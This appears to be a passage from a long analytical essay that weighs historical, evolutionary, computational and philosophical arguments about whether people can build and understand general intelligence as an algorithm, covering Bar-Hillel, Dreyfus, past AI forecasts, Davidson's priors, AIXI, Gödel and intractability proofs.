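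Language models now do some of this work, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games. One training process produced both the parts and the connections between them. This supports the building claim, since nobody had to join the parts by hand. It gives less support to the understanding claim, because people can explain many of the methods for solving a problem that has already been described, but not how a model arrives at the description.

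## How far the record supports the prediction

Anyone who expects researchers to turn general intelligence into an algorithm because they have done the same with other abilities relies on two premises:

1. Researchers have turned many mental abilities into methods.
2. The remaining abilities are like those in the ways that matter.

If both are true, researchers will probably turn the remaining abilities into methods too.

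The first premise is true if a trained network counts as a method. If a method has to be a procedure that people can state, the list of successes is much shorter and includes means-ends analysis, Deep Blue's search, the temporal-difference rule and the fly's compass. The understanding claim therefore rests on far fewer successes than the building claim. The second premise is harder to assess because it concerns abilities that nobody has explained yet.

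### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the philosopher who gave up on fully automatic translation in 1960, accused AI's optimists of assuming that because the first step had succeeded, more steps of the same kind would take them to their goal. He called this the first-step fallacy. Hubert Dreyfus adopted the phrase and compared the fallacy to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky.

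Machine translation had followed this pattern, according to Bar-Hillel's *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962). By 1952, researchers had simulated by hand a program that did little more than look up each Russian word in a dictionary. With enough effort, an expert reader could usually understand the result. Researchers then solved thousands of smaller problems, such as how to handle idioms, but by one estimate people still took four times as long to read a machine translation as a human one.

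Bar-Hillel called complete automation "wholly utopian". He blamed the remaining errors on missing background knowledge, as in his example of the box in the pen, and believed computers could never acquire that knowledge.

He was right that better dictionaries and grammars would not be enough. But he had called the idea of using learning machines for translation premature at best, and language models later picked up a great deal of background knowledge from text. So the first-step fallacy is a good objection to extrapolating one method's progress, but a weaker objection to expecting that somebody will find another method. The comparison with climbing a hill to reach the sky is also circular, because it treats the limits of a method in AI as already known, and nobody knows how far a given method can go.

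Dreyfus also extrapolated, but from AI's failures. In the mid-1960s he argued that AI had stagnated after its early successes, and that this revealed a boundary between the kinds of intelligent activity that digital computers could handle and the kinds they could not. He placed draughts in the first group and chess in the second.

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that this was bad reasoning and sometimes bad arithmetic. For example, Dreyfus had written that a draughts program could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves ahead. Papert reckoned that such a program would take centuries to play one game, even with only five legal moves in each position.

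Papert's more important objection was logical: the failure of one program does not show that every program will fail, particularly when the computers are tiny and the programs are full of bugs. Dreyfus also had not said how he measured progress, and he took most of his examples from an anthology published in 1963. While one of his papers was in press, he lost a game to a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt.

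Papert listed four barriers that might stop a project: it might be impossible for any finite machine, require a theory that nobody has, cost too much, or need more talented people than there are. He thought the main obstacles were money and people, because a truly intelligent system would need a very large amount of knowledge. He described two kinds of extremist, Dreyfus's followers and those who hoped that intelligence would emerge from machines that were self-organising or "merely unintelligible". Papert was right that machines could go much further but wrong about how, because today's large networks are closer to what the second group hoped for than to what he recommended.

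Dreyfus's reputation has improved since. The introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) already presents the book as a view of a bygone period rather than one side of a live controversy. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls his early criticisms astoundingly prescient, especially about context and the unconscious processes people use to recognise things. But Papert's logical point still stands, and the best example is that language models succeeded where hand-written rules had failed.

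### Easier problems first

The problems AI has solved may be an unrepresentative sample, because researchers may have solved the easiest ones first. Similarly, a student who answers seven out of ten exam questions, starting with those that look easiest, does not have a 70% chance of answering the eighth. Armstrong and colleagues point out that people could have raised this worry as early as 1955, when the successes of logic and information theory might already have been the easy ones.

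Unlike the student, AI researchers did not know which questions were easy. They worked on chess, vision and translation within a few years of each other, and many expected translation to go quickly. Translation then looked hopeless for a time, but language later became AI's greatest success. Decades of failure to reproduce an ability are therefore only weak evidence that it differs in kind from the abilities researchers have already reproduced.

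Selection bias is a more serious problem for the understanding claim. Researchers chose to explain clock arithmetic and the fly's compass partly because both looked manageable, whereas general intelligence does not.

The remaining part may also be much larger than it looks. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, warns that when people divide a research question into smaller ones, one of them may contain nearly all the difficulty. Here, that could plausibly be the question of how a mind decides what is relevant in a new situation. The General Problem Solver, temporal-difference learning and Cyc all left much of that judgment to people.

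### Why expect more of the same?

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that no general rule determines when an induction is sound. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compared two inferences of the same form. The first is that because some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, all samples do. The second is that because some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, all samples do. Only the first is sound, because bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. In Norton's view, every sound induction depends on some such fact about its subject.

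Success in building some mental abilities is some evidence that others can be built too, because much the same method of updating a network's weights has worked for photographs, board games, text and robot arms. A large network can apparently learn very different abilities if it has enough examples or a reliable reward. The evidence is weaker for abilities where these are scarce. For instance, there are few recordings of the forces in a person's hands, and everyday decisions seldom have a clear test of success.

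The understanding claim would have similar support if systems with an ability generally used a method short enough for people to state. This is true for clock arithmetic, but nobody knows whether it is true for conversation, and Lillicrap and Kording think it is false for strong play at Go.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest another test, which is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the pattern would still have appeared. If computer games had not created a market for fast graphics processors, or if people had not put trillions of words online, machines might still be poor at language. Machines have acquired one ability after another partly because of such accidents, which is a reason not to treat the pattern as a law.

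The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Norton and, following Karl Popper, denies that people learn about the future by extrapolating from the past at all. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, he recalled seeing thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, and not being surprised when years began with 20 instead. He expected the change because he knew how calendars work, and the number he had seen made no difference.

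Deutsch thinks machines can have general intelligence, but his reasons come from physics, not the history of AI. He argued that researchers would first need a theory of how minds create new explanations, and he compared trying without one to building ever taller skyscrapers in the hope that they would fly. That now looks much too pessimistic, since language models have acquired a wide range of abilities without any such theory. But his demand for an explanation is still reasonable. Anyone who predicts that people will understand general intelligence should be able to say why it has principles that people can grasp, and a list of past successes does not explain this.

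### Life, fire and other former mysteries

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer a reason from outside AI. In If Anyone Builds It, they compare intelligence with things people once thought nobody could explain. Vitalists believed that physics and chemistry could not account for living things. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin said biologists were coming to accept a "vital principle" again. Fifty years later, James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA.

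Comparing intelligence to mysteries that scientists have since solved is a good answer to people who consider it too mysterious to explain. How mysterious something seems depends on what people know at the time, and is poor evidence about what they will find out. But the comparison is a weaker argument that scientists will explain intelligence, because it starts from the mysteries they have solved. An unsolved mystery never counts as a failure, since somebody may still solve it.

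A list made in advance avoids this problem. In 1880 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond named seven "world riddles":

- the nature of matter and force
- the origin of motion
- the origin of life
- the apparent design in nature
- the origin of sensation
- rational thought and the origin of language
- free will

Biologists explain the apparent design by natural selection. Physicists have learned an enormous amount about matter and motion without settling what matter ultimately is or why anything moves at all. Nobody knows how life began, and philosophers still argue about sensation and free will. Du Bois-Reymond considered thought and language solvable, so his list is no bad omen for intelligence in particular. But one clear success out of seven in almost 150 years is a much worse score than the examples of life and fire suggest. (A few old problems have no solution at all, as mathematicians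 proved for squaring the circle with ruler and compasses.)

Yudkowsky and Soares know that past successes are not enough, so they also argue that intelligence has regularities to explain. Fire burns in similar ways in many places, so there is something to explain, whereas nothing explains why last week's lottery drew the numbers it did. Intelligence also recurs, in that a human brain can handle very different tasks, while a bee's brain is specialised for hives and cannot also build dams. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that neuroscientists could reasonably have suspected there were no deep principles to find if they had discovered a separate brain area for each of these tasks.

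This is the kind of fact Norton asks for, and it strengthens the argument considerably. But it is better evidence that these abilities have a common source than that people can describe that source briefly. A large language model also handles very different tasks with a single set of weights, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves are not sure that such a model has a complete short description.

Supporters of the prediction could answer that people may understand the principles of intelligence without having a complete description of it. Biologists can state natural selection and the genetic code in a few paragraphs, but nobody can give a short account of everything that happens in a cell. If intelligence turns out like life, people will have a few general principles and databases full of details. Whether they would then understand intelligence depends on how much they can use the principles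 to predict what a mind will do and where it will fail.

### Past forecasts

Early forecasts extrapolated from AI's history were too optimistic, which suggests that this history is not a good guide to the field's future. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in the foreseeable future they would handle as wide a range of problems as people do. In 1965 he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

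Armstrong and colleagues find a similar inference behind the Dartmouth proposal of 1955. Its four proposers were used to taking a complicated problem, making a simple model of it and improving the model until it worked. Intelligence looked like another such problem. Dreyfus, an outsider, complained about this kind of optimism and forecast the following decades better than the proposal did, even though the proposal should have been the more reliable guide given what people knew at the time.

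Forecasters of AI lack most of what makes experts good at prediction. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and finds out the next day whether it was right. Someone who predicts human-level AI is predicting an event that will happen at most once, and may never get any feedback. Armstrong and colleagues used a collection of 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of them put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

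They also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, a result that Armstrong and Sotala first published in 2012. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet. The column that seemed to identify experts recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, so Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec counted sometimes as experts and sometimes as non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

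Armstrong then compared the predictions of four groups. The share that put general AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% for researchers who specialised in it, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everybody else. The specialists' greater optimism may not come from greater knowledge, because people who already expect general AI soon are presumably more likely to specialise in it.

Other forecasters have used the same history to predict very slow progress. Robin Hanson, the economist who doubts that people have a single general ability, worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. He recounts in *AI Progress Estimate* that in 2012 he asked a few researchers with twenty years in their fields how far those fields had come towards human-level ability in that time. They mostly answered 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take 200 to 400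 years in total. He sensibly asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because a later definition might include only the parts that went well.

He kept adding answers until 2017, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists them by field. If a field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years, it needs another 20/*f* − 20 years at the same rate:

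| Field, respondent and year | Progress in twenty years | Further years needed at that rate | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (Claire Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 80 | Language models translate, converse and write code |
| Knowledge representation (Murray Shanahan, 2012) | 10% | 180 | Models have learned much common sense from text, but not in a form that people can read |
| Analogical reasoning (Melanie Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 380 | Models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, a related skill |
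| Robotic grasping and manipulation (Aaron Dollar, 2014) | under 1% | over 1,980 | Robots often grasp unfamiliar objects but still fail at most tasks with them |
| Explanations people can understand (Thore Husfeldt, 2017) | under 0.5% | over 3,980 | Models write clear explanations, which need not match how they reached their answers |

Cardie's estimate was one of the most optimistic, but it still implied that language would take until 2093. The estimates for the two slowest fields have held up better so far.

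The respondents may have described the past quite accurately, but it is a mistake to assume that progress continues in a straight line. Suppose someone invests £1 at 10% a year and wants £100. After 24 years she has about £10, a tenth of her goal. If she extrapolated those years in a straight line, she would expect to wait more than 200 years longer, but she needs only another 24. The computing power that researchers could afford was also growing exponentially, so there was reason to expect more progress in later years than in earlier ones.

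Different respondents also give very different answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same method to two surveys. Counting from 2020, it calculates a median of 372 years to human-level AI (HLAI) from Hanson's respondents and 36 years from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, two-thirds of whom said that progress was accelerating. Among the eight researchers in the 2016 survey with at least twenty years' experience, the figure was 142 years. Results that vary this much between respondents are of little use for planning.

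### Three calculations

The three calculations below are illustrations for readers who still want a number. All their inputs are assumptions, so they are useful mainly for seeing which assumptions matter.

**Ten more abilities.** Suppose general intelligence requires ten further abilities, and the record justifies 90% confidence that researchers will master each one. If the ten are independent, the probability that researchers will master all of them is

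0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If a single discovery would deliver either all ten or none, the probability is 90%.

Tom Davidson uses a similar model in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy. He points out that assuming independence rules out inferring anything about the remaining parts from those that were easy to solve. But the argument from history depends on that inference. Someone who relies on it assumes that the abilities resemble one another, and so should not multiply their probabilities as if they were unrelated.

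Because the abilities share a learning rule, the probability for the building claim is probably nearer 90% than 35%. Explanations have carried over much less well from one case to the next, so it is more realistic to treat the abilities as independent for the understanding claim. For that claim, 90% per ability is also generous, because people can explain so few abilities so far.

**Unknown difficulty.** Suppose solving a problem takes some fixed amount of effort, and nobody knows even roughly how much. Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the solution is as likely to need between 1,000 and 10,000 units of effort as between 10,000 and 100,000. If people have spent *z* units without success and the most the problem could need is *y*, the chance that they solve it by the time they have spent twice as much is

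ln 2 / ln(*y*/*z*)

With a thousand units spent and a maximum of a million, this is 0.693/6.908, or about 10%.

The chance is 30% if the maximum is 10,000 units, but 5% if it is a billion. The record has information about how much effort people have spent, but hardly any about the maximum. The formula also assumes that the problem has a solution, but Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems will turn out to be impossible.

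**Seventy years of failure.** Davidson wanted to know how much people should conclude from the fact that nobody has built a general AI yet. He counts each year as an attempt with an unknown chance of success, and lowers his estimate of that chance after each failure. If the chance in the first year is 1 in 300, his preferred rule puts it at 1 in 301 after one failure, 1 in 302 after two, and so on. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then

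299 / (299 + *n*)

As *n* grows, this approaches zero, so the rule assumes that success will come eventually. Davidson therefore also reserves some probability for the possibility that general AI is impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 put 10% on "never". If success is possible, the probability of seventy failures is 299/369, or 81%. If it is impossible, the probability is 100%. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of "never" after seventy failed years:

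0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.81) ≈ 0.12

Someone might start with a 10% probability that general intelligence will never be reverse-engineered into an algorithm. If they also gave the first year a 1 in 300 chance of success, seventy years of failure raise that probability only to 12%, because they would have expected a long wait anyway. If they gave the first year an even chance, the same failures are far more surprising and raise it to 89%.

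Davidson counts programs as a success only if they can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost, so people who already credit language models with general intelligence can still count the seventy years as failures. His rule deliberately ignores how close the programs have come, which for many people is the most important evidence. But the result is useful for the understanding claim, because nobody is close to explaining general intelligence. If people had good reason in 1956 to expect that an explanation would take centuries, the lack of one today is hardly evidence that nobody will ever find it.

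### When AI systems do the research

People did nearly all the research behind these cases, but AI systems have now begun to do some research too. That could make forecasts based on calendar years obsolete. When Davidson counted attempts by years, his central estimate for general AI by 2036 was 4%. Counting them by growth in the number of researcher-years raised it to 8%, and by growth in computing power to 15%. He made these estimates before AI systems could do much research, and if each system counted as a researcher, the number of attempts could grow far faster. In Cotton-Barratt's model with a maximum of a million units, doubling total effort gives a 10% chance of success, and increasing it tenfold gives a 33% chance.

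It is not clear how much AI systems can contribute. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which is encouraging. But when Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions from two papers, the agents satisfied neither paper's authors.

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that can be solved by grind, meaning enough hard work and resources, from problems that need a new insight. AI systems can clearly do a lot of grind, and the proof suggests they can also produce some insight, at least in mathematics, where others can check the answer. They have done worse where someone has to judge whether a result is convincing or worth having, though two cases are weak evidence.

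Research on how networks work falls somewhere in between. An explanation of a network can be tested, because it should predict what happens when someone changes the weights or the input. Developers could therefore reward AI systems for explanations that make correct predictions, and the systems could search through far more candidates than people could. This would make up for much of the shortage of talented people, which Papert considered one of the main barriers. It would not help if general intelligence has no short explanation. Researchers would also have to check whether people can learn from what the AI systems find, as Schut and colleagues did with chess grandmasters.

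## Arguments that do not depend on AI's record

Some arguments about whether people can turn general intelligence into an algorithm would be just as strong or weak if nobody had ever written an AI program. They come from physics, biology and mathematics, and most bear on only one or two of the three claims about building, understanding and the brain.

### Brains as physical systems

The simplest argument for the building claim is that brains are physical. In his MIRI post on background claims, Soares argues that if certain versions of the Church-Turing thesis hold, computers can in principle reproduce the input and output of any physical system, including a brain.

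The original thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in 1936, is too weak for Soares's argument. It holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute anything a person can work out by following exact instructions with pencil and paper. But a brain might do things that nobody could do by following instructions. Soares needs a physical version of the thesis, in which a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, or at least every process in a brain, as accurately as anyone likes.

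Nobody has proved the physical version, and a newly discovered process could refute it. But physicists routinely compute the consequences of the known laws, and nothing known about neurons suggests they are an exception. Brains also tolerate small errors. People can still think when their temperature rises by a degree, so a simulation should not need infinite precision.

This is a good argument for a narrow conclusion, because "in principle" allows a computer of any size to run for any length of time. A simulated brain would also make the building claim true even if nobody understood how the brain worked, much as Jonas and Kording could run a simulated microprocessor without being able to explain it.

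### From apes to people

Soares argues from evolution that people can reverse-engineer general intelligence in practice. The genus *Homo* separated from its relatives about 2.8 million years ago, or roughly 110,000 generations. Natural selection cannot build much complicated machinery in that time, so the building blocks of general intelligence must already have existed in apes. Because dolphins are also fairly intelligent, he thinks these building blocks may go back to the mouse-sized ancestor of dolphins and people.

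The mouse brain itself took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Soares still finds it hard to believe that engineers will take many centuries to reach mouse-level intelligence, "given rapid advances in the field of AI", so this part of his argument does depend on AI's record.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised another difficulty in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Even if intelligent life evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders about this must live on one of those planets. People would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet whether that was easy or almost impossible, so their own existence is weak evidence of how hard it was.

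This warning matters less for the last step than for the earlier ones. Robin Hanson worked out in the 1990s how such lucky histories should look. Suppose a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years, and intelligence requires five steps that would each normally take far longer than that. On the rare planets where all five happen in time, they are about 830 million years apart on average. The probability that a particular step takes ten million years or less is

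1 − (1 − 0.01/5)⁵ ≈ 0.01

The human and chimpanzee lines separated less than ten million years ago, so the change from ape to human was probably not one of these flukes, though the evolution of nervous systems might have been.

The argument therefore supports the building claim, at least for anyone who can already build something like an ape, but it supports the understanding claim only in part. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 750 megabytes of information, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. This limits how complicated the inherited design can be, including the brain's learning rules, but it doesn't limit the complexity of what a person learns in a lifetime. That learning includes language, arithmetic and most of the other things people can do and apes can't.

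### Simple principles or special cases

Whether people can understand general intelligence depends on how it is structured. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár 2010) contrasts two possibilities. Efficient algorithms for general intelligence might follow from a few simple principles, as much of physics does. John McCarthy seems to have expected this when he said that human-level AI might take 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Or the mind might be a set of special tools that evolution added one by one. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared such a mind to a Swiss army knife.

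Much of the evidence Salamon and colleagues weigh is biological. Brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species, as one would expect if evolution could make animals more intelligent by adding more of the same structures. If every improvement needed a new mechanism, growth alone would not help. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it is not very hard for evolution to find once an animal has a nervous system.

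Other evidence is mixed. Moravec's contrast between seeing and arithmetic suggests that specialized abilities evolve more easily than general ones. But people seem to handle new problems partly by reusing old abilities, for example by picturing an abstract idea. Human culture has become more capable through general inventions such as the scientific method, but also through many specialized ones such as potato farming.

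The No Free Lunch theorems show that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible worlds. For every possible world where a learner that has seen a thousand sunrises correctly predicts another, there is one where the sun fails to rise the next day. A learner can therefore be general only if the world has widespread regularities and the learner's assumptions fit them. This means a theory of intelligence has to include something about the world, though its principles could still be simple.

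Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favours simple principles, and called this conclusion extremely preliminary. That still seems about right. The evidence from brain size and separate evolution suggests that there is a learning method that works better at larger scale, but not that the results of learning are simple.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, made a bolder claim in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argued that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. His main evidence is that people invented farming, science and computers without a more advanced civilisation to copy from, and with much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors. He locates the core in the learning algorithm of the cortex, a part of the brain with a similar layout throughout. He thinks drives such as hunger come from a separate,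 messier part.

If Byrnes is right, all three claims could come true while people still understand only how a mind learns. His argument from history is a good reason to think brains have a powerful learning method, but a weaker reason to think the method is simple. A uniform layout doesn't settle whether it is simple, since even a microprocessor with only one type of transistor can be hard to explain.

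### AIXI

There is already an exact definition of an ideal general agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in 2000 and called the agent AIXI. At each step, AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed so far, trusts shorter programs more, and chooses the action that leads to the most reward on average. In symbols, its action at step *k* is

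```
a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k,r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m,r_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_{q} 2^(−length(q))
```

- *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, and *m* is the last step the agent plans for.
- *q* runs over all programs that, given the agent's actions, would produce the observations and rewards up to step *m*, both those it has already received and those it is considering.
- The length of *q* is in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.
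- The curly brackets contain whatever each maximum or sum runs over. The alternation resembles minimax in chess, with an average over what the world might do in place of an opponent's best reply.

Suppose AIXI has to choose between two doors, and only two programs fit its experience. The first is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 behind the left door and nothing behind the right. The second is 12 bits long and predicts nothing behind the left door and a reward of 3 behind the right. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left door and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the right, so AIXI goes left. If the second program predicted a reward of 5 behind the right door, AIXI would go right.

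No computer can run AIXI. Some programs never stop, and Turing proved that no method can identify all of them, so a computer could never be sure that it had found every program that fits. Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the calculation possible but not practical. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years.

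Soares still finds AIXI encouraging, and in his other MIRI post he compares it with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from the ones before. Shannon's 1950 paper explained how a computer with enough time could play perfectly, and Deep Blue followed decades later. Soares thinks a solution in principle supplies the concepts that people need for a practical one. He adds that DeepMind's founders counted co-founder Shane Legg's thesis on AIXI among four signs that it was time to start work on general AI.

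AIXI is only partly comparable to Shannon's perfect chess player. It does give an exact account of what an ideal agent would compute, which general intelligence otherwise lacks at the top level of Marr's scheme. But Shannon's player would eventually finish its calculation, and AIXI never would. Deep Blue was also a cut-down version of Shannon's search, so people who understood the theory understood most of the machine. Language models did not come from cutting down AIXI. Although they and AIXI both predict what comes next, knowing Hutter's formula does not help anyone explain how a language model answers a question.

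Soares himself points out that the formula also leaves out part of the problem. AIXI uses only each program's predictions, not its internal workings. This works if the goal is a reward that arrives from outside. But if the goal were to make as much diamond as possible, the agent would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. In 2015 nobody could say how to program that, even on a computer the size of Jupiter.

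### Gödel's theorem

If the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose are right, all three claims are false. Their argument rests on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any system *F* of axioms and rules that a computer can check and that covers ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement *G* that is true exactly if *F* cannot prove it. If *F* proved *G*, it could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving that *G* is false. So if *F* is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its opposite, it cannot prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.

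Lucas argued in 1961 that this makes minds different from machines. He reasoned that a computer that proves theorems corresponds to some system *F*, and that a mathematician can see that its *G* is true although the computer can never prove it. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that brains must use a physical process that no computer can simulate. He therefore rejects the physical version of the Church-Turing thesis.

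The standard reply is that the mathematician knows only that *G* is true *if* *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician would have to know that *F* is consistent. Nobody could simply see that a system complicated enough to match a human mind is consistent. Even experts make mistakes with far simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in axioms that the logician Gottlob Frege had published as the foundation of arithmetic. An intelligent machine also doesn't have to be a consistent system. It could guess, make mistakes and correct them, as mathematicians do.

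Most logicians and philosophers accept some version of this reply. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, points out that Turing's result about programs that never stop is generally accepted, but no proof that some part of thinking is uncomputable has been. He concludes that there is no known logical reason why AI should fail.

Gödel's theorem may still limit understanding in one respect. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that if a person is a machine, the person may be unable to find out which one. Suppose neuroscientists recovered the procedure behind a mathematician's reasoning. If the procedure were consistent, the mathematician could not prove its consistency by the same reasoning. But the neuroscientists could still establish by experiment that it was the right procedure, which is all the brain claim requires.

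### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that the obstacle is complexity. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. To do so, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
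3. The brain is a complex system. Its behaviour depends on more than its last few states, and averages over time and space lose essential information.
4. Nobody can model such systems mathematically well enough to predict them.
5. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only that *known* mathematics is inadequate, yet conclude that no mathematics could ever be adequate. Turing proved that no possible method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. Instead, they cite the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not happen.

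Rapaport also doubts that a machine needs such a precise model. People drive cars and hold conversations with very incomplete knowledge of the world, and a machine only has to perform somewhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the errors in any approximate model of a complex system grow exponentially. Errors grow this way in weather forecasts too, which fail to predict the actual weather a few weeks ahead, but the simulated weather still looks realistic. Similarly, a simulated brain might still be able to think even if its thoughts soon differed from those of the original.

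The first step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument now looks the weakest, because language models have acquired many human abilities without emulating a brain. The argument therefore counts little against the building claim. It counts more against the brain claim if that claim requires predicting what a particular person will do next. But the brain claim may not require such predictions, since people can understand the principles of weather without predicting next month's storms.

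### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a proof. They grant that thinking may be computation, and therefore that a program with human intelligence could exist. But they argue that nobody can find it by learning from data because the task is intractable, meaning the effort required grows so fast with the size of the problem that it soon exceeds anything available.

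They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real one. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution *D* of pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, present or future. She needs to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit, that does slightly better than chance:

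Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *B*ₛ is the set of things people might do in situation *s*, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. If people might do 4 things out of 100, a random guess is right 4% of the time, and *A* has to beat that by a small margin *ε*. The margin may shrink as *n*, the length of the situation's description, grows, but not too fast. The method also needs to succeed only some of the time.

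The proof links this task to an abstract problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that pair a string of zeros and ones with a single zero or one, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts the second item perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, on assumptions that most computer scientists accept. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

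1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the single digits as behaviours, and give the examples to her method.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat the whole process several times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, her method will very probably find one that beats chance. If none exists, it cannot. The test therefore reveals which case is true.
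5. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible. So Dr Ingenia has no such method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out a flaw in the second step, where *D* changes its meaning. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to arbitrary strings. A method might work on human behaviour and fail on arbitrary strings, just as someone who can learn any human language may not be able to break every cipher. If the task is instead to learn from any distribution, the proof works, but it shows only that some things cannot be learned, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

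Guerzhoy also tests the reasoning by replacing "human behaviour" with "the right labels for ImageNet photographs". Every step stays the same, and the conclusion becomes that no network can learn to label the photographs, but AlexNet did so in 2012. It succeeded because convolutional networks suit the structure of photographs. Human behaviour has structure too (chess players, for instance, follow the rules of chess), and a learning method can have built-in assumptions that fit it.

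He considers two ways to repair the proof. One is to define human-like behaviour exactly, which nobody has done. The other is to find some part of that behaviour that is unlearnable, perhaps because people can carry out almost any algorithm. But people usually need pen and paper to do that, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps has an easier task. He doesn't claim to have proved that learning will succeed.

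Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Children also learn human behaviour from a limited number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution gave children a head start, but that is the kind of built-in assumption Guerzhoy has in mind.

Their reading of current AI is hard to test as well. They write that anyone who thinks an AI system is very human-like is not testing it critically enough, so any success would be attributed to uncritical testing. We also cannot tell from a theorem about how fast the effort grows at what size the task becomes infeasible.

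In another paper, van Rooij and Guest call AI systems decoys that only look like minds and cannot scale up. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts objections to language models by the computational limit they appeal to, and treats the 2024 proof as an example of how formalizing an argument helps expose its flaws.

If the proof worked, it would also count against decomposition. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if researchers could quickly model every part of human thinking and quickly join the parts, they would have a fast way to model the whole, which the theorem excludes. So even if researchers could model all the parts, they could not join them in a reasonable time. This conclusion has the same flaw as the theorem, but it is a useful reminder that joining the parts may be the hardest step.

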